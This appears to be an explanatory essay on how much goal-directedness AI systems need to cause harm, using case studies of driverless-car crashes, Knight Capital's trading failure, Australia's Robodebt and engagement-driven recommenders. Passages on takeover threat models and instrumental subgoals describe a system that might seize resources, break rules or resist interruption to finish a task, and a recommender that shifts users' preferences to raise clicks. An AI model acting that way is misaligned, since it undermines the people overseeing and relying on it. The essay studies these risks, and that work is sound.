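# How much goal-directedness AI systems need in order to cause harm

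## What the question means and the terms it needs

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about a particular outcome. The best-known arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous rely on this concept. They describe a future system that pursues an outcome so ably and persistently that it takes power away from people in order to secure it. AI can also cause harm in a much more ordinary way. For example, a driverless car may hit a person it failed to recognise in the road, even though the collision does nothing to help it reach its destination.

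Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls hazards like the car's incompetence-based, because the model fails at something people want it to do. A hazard is competence-based if the model succeeds at something people don't want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI takeover, sees the danger entirely in competence-based hazards. In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), he fears AI that "predicts correctly and steers successfully", not AI that "tried to help and made a mistake".

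Goal-directedness and harm both come in degrees, so the useful question is how much goal-directedness it takes to produce a given amount of harm. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, observes that a rock would not bring about disaster, while something that perfectly pursued a goal might. Where the danger begins between those two is an empirical question.

### Three sizes of harm

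A large harm may require far more goal-directedness than a small one. Small harms are accidents with few victims, such as a collision. Medium harms are damage to institutions or to many people. The largest harms are human extinction and takeover, where takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control, against people's wishes, over matters that people would otherwise decide.

California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced models, gives a lower bound for the middle size of harm. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. Chin uses "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and keeps "existential" for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.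 So two writers who seem to disagree about whether a system without goals could cause a catastrophe may only be using the word differently.

The California definition also shows that harm of the middle size doesn't always require a model to have goals. It covers a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a model needs no goal of its own, since the person asking for help supplies one. The definition also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a crime such as theft or extortion if a human did it. It also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, which is harder to picture without some kind of goal. Because the law requires a "single incident", it leaves out damage that builds up slowly over a great many small decisions, though such damage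 can affect as many people.

### Goal-directedness, competence and autonomy

In everyday speech, a goal is something a person has in mind, but most work on AI uses a less demanding definition. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung calls a system goal-directed in a minimal sense if it heads for certain states from many starting points and restores them after a disturbance, so that describing it as having a goal helps to predict what it will do. A bacterium that reliably avoids noxious stimuli meets this definition, and so does a chess program. A pocket calculator does not, because it has no state that it keeps returning to. The definition does not require consciousness or a feeling of wanting. Some researchers doubt that goal-directedness is an objective property, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure it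 objectively.

Competence differs from goal-directedness in that it is how well a system can do something, whatever its goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal. They asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights the models could measure only with random error. A model that is bad at measuring may pick the wrong blocks and still count as fully goal-directed, provided it did the best it could. If a model measures well when that is its only task but takes too few readings when building a tower, it is competent but less goal-directed.

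The distinction between ability and goal-directedness matters when interpreting a failure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system that fails consistently may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it. An AI that tried and failed to break into a bank's computers would be harmless that day, even though it was goal-directed.

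Autonomy is how far and for how long a system operates without a person approving or correcting what it does. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts a scale for self-driving vehicles. At level 0, the system can act only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates. At level 2, it carries out a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control at any moment. At level 4, it handles everything by itself in certain circumstances, and at level 5 it handles everything without any oversight. At higher levels, an error can continue for longer before anyone steps in. The scale does not measure what the system is pursuing or how hard it pursues it.

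### Agency as a cluster of properties

"Agent" has no settled meaning, though companies use the word for AI systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and tool use. Many researchers have stopped looking for a line between agents and other systems. They treat agency as a cluster of properties, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

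The most influential list of these properties for the study of harm comes from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They name four characteristics that raise a system's agency, especially in combination:

- *Underspecification*: how far the system can reach a goal that people give it without their spelling out the way to reach it.
- *Directness of impact*: how far its actions affect the world with no human in between.
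- *Goal-directedness*: how far it acts as if somebody had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or makes predictions a long way ahead.

Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, opens the results, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system would take only the topic and do the rest, and the user would neither need to pick the relevant papers nor be able to. The two systems differ mostly in underspecification. A human still reads the finished review, so any effect beyond that reader remains indirect.

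Directness matters because it determines whether a person has a chance to stop the harm. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, observes that chatbots often cause harm when someone acts on their output, such as by running malicious code the chatbot wrote. An agent that can break into websites can do damage without anyone acting on its output.

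Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy using the example of factory robots. Many of these robots run for long periods without an operator, but they work only within the factory and affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues call them autonomous without agency. The example fits a little awkwardly with their own list of agency's characteristics, because a welding arm acts on metal with nobody in between and so scores well on directness of impact. It most clearly lacks underspecification, at least in the usual case where engineers have programmed each movement in advance.

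Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems on four scales from 0 to 5 instead of giving each system a single score. The scales cover autonomy; efficacy, which is the power to affect an environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is; the complexity of the goals a system can handle; and generality, which is the breadth of tasks it can do. They use four older systems as examples.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
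|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car equals or beats the other three systems on everything except generality. It can kill someone on the road but can do very little anywhere else, so it is clearly not the most likely of the four to seize power. Agency therefore can't be a single quantity that danger rises with. The table also has no column for how hard a system pursues its goal or how long it keeps that goal. Goal complexity measures how intricate a goal the system can manage, and a system could manage an intricate goal without pursuing it hard.

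Researchers disagree about whether intelligence is part of agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts it as one of three "pillars" of agency, along with goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) defines agency by rigid preferences, independent operation and persistent goals, and treats it as independent of intelligence. Separating agency from intelligence is more useful for a question about harm, because a highly intelligent system with weak goals is dangerous in different ways from a less intelligent system with strong goals.

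### From a thermostat to a mining empire

Grace uses a scale of thermostats to illustrate what more goal-directedness might look like. The scale starts with a thermostat, followed by one with a better algorithm for adjusting the heat, and then one that also controls the windows intelligently. A system far along the scale takes every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It upgrades the house, buys research and development, influences the culture of the people around it and builds "a vast mining empire".

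The goal stays the same throughout, and nobody would object to it, but the range of means grows until the system competes with everyone else for resources. The limit of the scale is a utility maximiser, the term economists and philosophers use for something that ranks all outcomes consistently and always takes the action it expects to do best by that ranking. Grace points out that no physical system can do the necessary computation, so every real system falls short of the limit. People may not be very far along the scale, though she thinks they are close enough to maximisers to be alarming.

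She also warns that goal-directedness may vary along more than one dimension. A system might weigh its options very consistently yet have no tendency to change itself to become more consistent, and calling both traits "more agentic" hides the difference.

In the thermostat example, a system that moves up Grace's scale gains ability as well as determination, because building mines takes enormous competence. An ordinary thermostat that switches the heating on whenever the room gets cold is at the bottom of that scale. It would score near the top on the definition that Everitt and colleagues use, because it already puts everything it can do into its goal. Someone who hears that a system is "highly goal-directed" therefore needs to know whether the speaker means that it uses all the abilities it has, or that it will look for new and far-reaching ways to get its result.

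### Whose goal it is

A system's "goal" can also mean what its designer wants, what a user asks for, or what training has led the system to pursue. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers might build a travel assistant and train it on customer ratings. A customer then asks the assistant for a flight to Lisbon under 200 euros. Training might also have left the assistant with a tendency to seek high ratings, whatever the request and wherever it runs. Satisfied customers are the designer's goal, which the system itself need not have. The cheap flight is an assigned goal, which ends when the assistant has bought the ticket. High ratings are a persistent goal, because the system pursues them from one task to the next.

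In language models, it is easy to confuse goals acquired in training with goals assigned in a prompt. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a model that has only learned to reproduce the patterns of human text is not goal-directed, since it does not favour one state of the world over another. Further training on instructions and human feedback typically makes it goal-directed. Even without that training, a user can produce goal-directed behaviour by writing a goal into the prompt, because the model then continues the text as a person with that goal might. The paper also argues that a goal-directed system needs some persistent state to keep track of its goal. For an assigned goal, that state may be only a line of text that lasts as long as the conversation.

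*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) notes that a user may find it difficult or impossible to specify every plan and subgoal in advance, and that AI agency lets people hand over only the end goal. Some of the subgoals the system then works out for itself may be instrumental, meaning they are useful for many different purposes, such as getting money or access, or staying switched on. The travel assistant needs a means of payment and has to keep running until it has the ticket. These requirements are modest, but a harder task could require more money and wider access.

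Writers on AI risk take four broad positions on how much goal-directedness a given harm requires. The first is that serious harm requires no goals in the machine at all, since, as Chan and colleagues argue, even low-stakes decision systems can do destructive and lasting damage when their small effects add up. The second, close to the view in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, is that takeover in particular requires a system that pursues a goal strongly and for a long time, and has the intelligence and the means to act on it. The third, held by Grace among others, is that many useful systems may be only weakly goal-directed, and may stay safe for that reason. The fourth is that a system needs no lasting goal of its own to cause harm, because one that pursues an assigned task hard enough may break rules, take resources or resist interruption before the task is over.

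## Driverless cars and harm from narrow goals

Accidents involving driverless cars provide the clearest support for the view that a machine can do serious harm without a lasting goal of its own. A driverless car has goals only in a modest sense. Someone gives it a destination, and its software keeps it in lane, applies traffic rules and avoids obstacles. The goal ends with the trip. The car still counts as goal-directed by Dung's minimal definition, since it returns to its lane after a disturbance and can take another route around a blocked street. Its accidents therefore can't show that a system without any goals does harm, though some software outside vehicles comes closer to showing this.

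To judge a goal's part in an accident, it helps to ask whether the outcome would have been different if the car had pursued the goal less strongly, or not at all. The answer differs between two of the best-documented accidents, one in Tempe, Arizona, and one in San Francisco.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with an experimental driving system it had developed, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

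The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. It then kept changing how it classified her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
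| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and the typical goal of that kind of object. For example, a bicycle in a traffic lane would normally travel along the lane. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions and had no record of her movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

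At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds, only hard braking could help. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay, which they called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second the system checked the hazard, and the operator could take over, though she received no alert. When the second ended, the system still could not prevent the collision within its braking limit, which was about three quarters of what police estimated the car could achieve on that road. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

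The operator was supposed to make up for the software's weaknesses. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the Uber system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

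A car with no destination, driving along the same road with the same software, would have hit Herzberg too. The crash resulted from failures of perception, design and supervision. If anything, the car pursued its goal of avoiding collisions too weakly. Its software could not use the car's full braking power, and Uber had disabled an emergency system. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as how fully a system uses its abilities for a goal. By that definition, more goal-directedness might have saved her. The software also wrongly attributed to Herzberg the goal of riding along the lane, and that mistake contributed to the crash.

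### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, an empty driverless taxi hit a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), reconstructs the crash from the reports of investigators Cruise had hired.

The woman entered a crosswalk against the signal while the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were accelerating towards it side by side. The Cruise software predicted that she would leave the car's lane in time. She did, but the car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she was in the lane. She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not use this information.

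The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. About a second later, the Cruise software stopped tracking her reliably. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, about 21 feet ahead of it. Braking at that moment would have avoided the collision, but the software sent no braking command until a quarter of a second before impact. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds later with her underneath.

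Up to this point the accident resembles the one in Tempe, with failures of perception and prediction and a late response. But the software had also classified the frontal collision as a side impact, partly because the car's body blocked its laser sensors' view of the area near the bumper. Moving out of traffic can make sense after a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car started to pull over to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

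The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. Her body resisted the car's motion so much that a front wheel spun, which triggered a fault mode that stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

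A goal made this accident worse. If the car had had nothing further to do once it stopped, it would have stayed where it was and would not have dragged her. Engineers had given the car this very narrow goal for safety, and it pursued the goal for only seven seconds, based on an incorrect model of its surroundings. The technical investigators identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman attributes the problem to functional insufficiency, meaning that a system can work as built and still be inadequate for the situation.

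Even this small degree of persistence mattered, because a routine that tolerated more wheel slip would have dragged the woman further. The accident is hard to place in Chin's division between hazards of incompetence and hazards of competence, since the car failed to recognise a person beneath it but was able to carry out the manoeuvre that hurt her.

### Full autonomy in a limited domain

Driverless cars are limited mainly in their domain, though people sometimes describe them as having "limited autonomy". SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, much as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the autonomy of AI systems. At Level 2, as the NTSB explains in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the system continuously assists with steering, acceleration and braking while the driver remains fully responsible. At Level 3, the car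 drives itself under certain conditions, but a person must take over when the car requests it. A Level 4 car needs nobody to take over within the places and conditions its designers intended, and Level 5 removes that restriction.

Driverless taxis such as those of Cruise and Waymo operate at Level 4. In the conditions they are designed for, they are highly autonomous, since no person approves each lane change or sits ready to brake. A Level 4 car must also be able to stop safely by itself when something goes wrong, which helps explain why the Cruise car could pull over without permission. Koopman argues that once the car lost track of a pedestrian it had probably hit, it should not have moved again until remote staff approved it.

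The Uber car officially had less autonomy than this, because its operator was supposed to watch the road. But nobody was checking what it did in the seconds before the crash. A system's autonomy in practice therefore depends partly on how its supervisors behave.

Driverless cars also have high directness of impact, because the software controls the steering and brakes with no person in between. But their goals and plans are modest. Uber's system could operate only on routes the company had already mapped. It used the mapped route as its starting plan and revised that plan continually as objects appeared. Its plan to steer around Herzberg lasted 0.3 seconds. A heavy vehicle at 40 mph can kill without long-term planning, whereas a chess program can't injure anyone even though it looks much further ahead.

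### Small failure rates in large fleets

An illustrative calculation shows how harm can grow without any change in goal-directedness. Suppose that a company operates 1,000 driverless cars. Each car has 20 risky encounters a day, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and the software fails in one encounter per million. The expected number of accidents a year is then:

1,000 cars × 20 encounters × 365 days ÷ 1,000,000 = 7.3

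With 100,000 cars, the same calculation gives 730 accidents a year. The increase comes entirely from the number of cars, since each car has the same goals as before and pursues them just as hard.

The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same as the fleet grows and that every encounter is equally risky. But all the cars in a fleet may run the same software, so a situation that causes one car to fail is likely to cause others to fail too. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on the same highway. A bad software update could also raise the failure rate of every car at once.

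The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, applied similar reasoning to a real fleet in 2025, after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars had by then driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. NHTSA concluded, partly from this mileage, that similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo has since reported driving more than four million miles a week.

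### Crash rates compared with human drivers

A growing fleet can have more accidents in total and still be safer than the drivers it replaces. The newest comparison comes from Waymo and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for average human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95 percent lower, which works out to about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. All these figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

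The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93 percent fewer with pedestrians. The reduction was only 48 percent for rear-end crashes, where a car that brakes promptly can still be hit by the driver behind it.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes enough data for other researchers to repeat the analysis. A larger problem is that people don't report all their crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this, using a national estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, but the true share may differ in the cities where it operates. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious injuries, so the correction can't explain the 95 percent reduction in those injuries.

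Waymo's cars also do better on insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population.

Databases of AI incidents are a weaker basis for comparison. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. But the incidents include near misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report to the police. They also come from several jurisdictions, while the mileage comes only from California.

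There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on city streets. It does not cover freeways, which the human benchmark leaves out, or other companies' cars.

Waymo's fleet is also a real counterpart to the illustrative one. At four million miles a week and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it would have about 140 injury crashes a year. Human drivers would have about 780 over the same distance. The lower rate is good for road safety, but it doesn't weaken the claim that harm can occur without persistent goals, since most human crashes don't serve the driver's goals either.

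### Investigations in 2026

NHTSA's main open inquiry into Waymo concerns school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars would stop or slow down for a bus with flashing lights, then drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or withdrawn its stop arm. Waymo finished updating the software on November 17, 2025. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had told NHTSA of five more incidents that month.

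In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. The query will assess whether Waymo's software fix for school bus violations was adequate. Most of the incidents that NHTSA had identified happened after the fix, according to the agency filing cited in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a finding, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

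California's Department of Motor Vehicles went further on November 11, 2026, and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to Paoletto, the department cited Waymo cars repeatedly entering construction zones and one trying to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It then filed two federal recalls, which cover closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The fix for closed lanes was still in development.

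These incidents look more like the dragging in San Francisco than the crash in Tempe. In each case the car continued its trip when something in front of it should have made it wait. That would fit a system pursuing a narrow assigned goal while misinterpreting the road, though investigators have not yet explained the later school bus incidents.

The largest federal inquiry concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance software. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that NHTSA is examining crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. The inquiry has reached a stage that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. A separate inquiry covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws, leading to nearly two dozen injuries. Because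 Tesla's new Cybercab taxis have no steering wheels or brake pedals, NHTSA also began to examine in September 2026 whether they comply with federal rules, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026).

The most widely reported Tesla crash of the year happened on June 19, 2026, when a Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself. The NTSB reported in July that he had switched on the driving software but had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) adds that police had arrested him for manslaughter. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it had not determined a probable cause. On the evidence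 so far, the crash should not count as harm from an automated system's goals, or even from its errors.

### How far such harms can grow

Someone who worries mainly about AI takeover could accept everything above and reply that such accidents are limited in scale and correctable. A car can hurt only the people near it, and hurting them does not help it achieve its goal. It also does not hide faults or prevent engineers from fixing them.

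The record partly supports this. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when the object's classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limit allowed even when it could not avoid a collision. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars 22 days after the San Francisco accident. The state also took Waymo's cars off the freeways by changing a permit.

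Correction can still be slow or incomplete, as the school bus incidents after Waymo's update suggest. It also depends on people sharing what they know. At Cruise, the delay came entirely from people, since the car had recorded everything. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) made public. Staff played or tried to play a video of the accident without pointing out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The lawyers concluded that the evidence they reviewed did not establish an intent to mislead regulators.

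The fleet calculation answers part of the objection. A limit on the harm one car can do does not limit the harm a fleet can do, since the total rises with every car a company adds. Seven hundred accidents a year would be a serious public harm, although California's SB 53 would not count them as a catastrophe because no single incident would be large enough.

But the calculation doesn't support the idea that such accidents could lead to takeover. The total grows only in proportion to the number of cars, and a company or regulator can reduce it by fixing the software or taking cars off the road. One accident doesn't make the next more likely, and no number of them would give the cars control over anything.

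## Large-scale harm from systems without goals of their own

Some automated systems can do damage much faster than a fleet of driverless cars because they can repeat a single error thousands or millions of times before anyone stops them. Two of the best-documented cases are a trading failure in the United States and a welfare scheme in Australia. Both systems applied rules that people had written, and neither learned anything, so these cases test more directly than driverless cars whether serious harm requires a machine with goals.

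### Knight Capital, 2012

On August 1, 2012, an error in order-routing software cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the error in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's software, called a router, split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent those to the stock exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had once done this, using a counter to stop when it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

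In late July 2012 Knight installed new code, which reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on August 1, orders with that setting ran the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders to the exchanges regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

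In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of all trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

Knight's staff had chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff could see the unwanted shares piling up, but the firm had no procedure for such an emergency. While looking for the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there as well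 and made the problem worse.

The counter tied the router's behaviour to an outcome. It made Power Peg work towards a filled order and stop on reaching it, which is a minimal form of goal-directedness. Once the counter no longer did this, the function had no state to work towards. The failure at Knight is therefore close to a pure case of harm without a goal, and a slightly more goal-directed router would have prevented it. The damage came from the router's speed, its direct access to the market and the lack of any automatic limit. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares were accumulating, but no software enforced it.

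The loss was less than half the $1 billion in property damage that would count as catastrophic under California's SB 53, and it fell largely on Knight itself. The firm also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments, affected far more people than the Knight failure and lasted for years. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations. The overview of its report, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme worked.

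Australian law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight. The tax office's figures from employers often covered a much longer period, up to a full year. Robodebt's software compared the employer's figure with the income the person had declared and prompted the person to explain any difference. If the person didn't explain it, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period it covered.

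Suppose that a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other half and correctly declares that she is earning nothing. If her employer has reported the whole year as her period of work, the software calculates:

13 fortnights × $1,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = $500 a fortnight

It then treats her as having earned $500 in every fortnight she was on benefits. If that is more than she could earn without losing benefits, she appears to owe the government money. The department that ran the scheme knew early on that the method was unreliable. Its own 2014 analysis found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

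Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year. They chose the cases most likely to involve an overpayment, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. From September 2016, the automated scheme sent out 20,000 notices a week. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Pilots had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact, partly because the letters went to old addresses. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

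The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. It later refunded 746 million Australian dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a call for a royal commission, estimated that about 433,000 people had received illegitimate debts. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement, under which the government will pay another $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. AAP also reports that some people went without food or died by suicide as a result of the scheme.

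The software had very little agency. The Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, called it "extremely rigid" because it could do nothing outside its fixed rules and would keep applying them until a person changed them. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, says it was not technically an AI system. Directness of impact was the only one of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics of agency that it had to any great degree. It could raise a debt without an official looking at the file, and the government could then take the money from the person's benefits or tax refund.

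The Robodebt system had no goals of its own, but it harmed hundreds of thousands of people and damaged trust in a public institution. The harm was medium in scale and falls outside SB 53's single-incident rule.

### Recommender systems

Knight's router did harm by malfunctioning, and Robodebt's averaging did harm by applying a bad rule. A recommender system, software that chooses the posts or videos a person sees, can do harm while working as its designers intended. Designers want to show each person things that person values, but value is hard to measure, so they commonly train the system on a proxy such as clicks or viewing time.

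A system that predicts clicks can improve its results by learning more about what people already like, or by changing what they like so that they click more or become easier to predict. Chan and colleagues, citing work by David Krueger and others, note that some training methods can lead even simple predictive algorithms to shift users' interests instead of getting better at prediction.

An invented example shows how this could happen without a plan. A company tests two versions of its recommender for a month. At the start, users click on 10 percent of calm posts and 12 percent of angry ones. Version A shows equal numbers of both, while version B shows nine angry posts for every calm one. Suppose that a month of version B makes its users more responsive to anger, so that they now click on 15 percent of angry posts, while version A's users stay the same. The click rates at the end of the month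 are:

Version A: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 12% = 11%

Version B: 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 15% = 14.5%

If version B had not changed its users, its rate would have been only 11.8 percent, so more than three quarters of its advantage comes from changing them. The company sees only that version B gets more clicks, and keeps it. Version B contains no representation of what users will be like in a month, and no one at the company needs to have intended the change. If the company repeats such tests for years, it may repeatedly select for versions that change people.

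A recommender trained on clicks fits Chan and colleagues' definition of goal-directedness well, so it is not goalless, but it does not have a goal of changing people. It is less clear that a recommender trained to maximise engagement over many months lacks this goal, because training could directly reward it for choosing posts by their effect on a user's later behaviour.

Experiments on real platforms provide mixed evidence on how much these systems shape people. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. Milli, Carroll and colleagues found in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification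 of divisive content on social media* (2025) that Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and that users did not prefer the political posts it selected for them.

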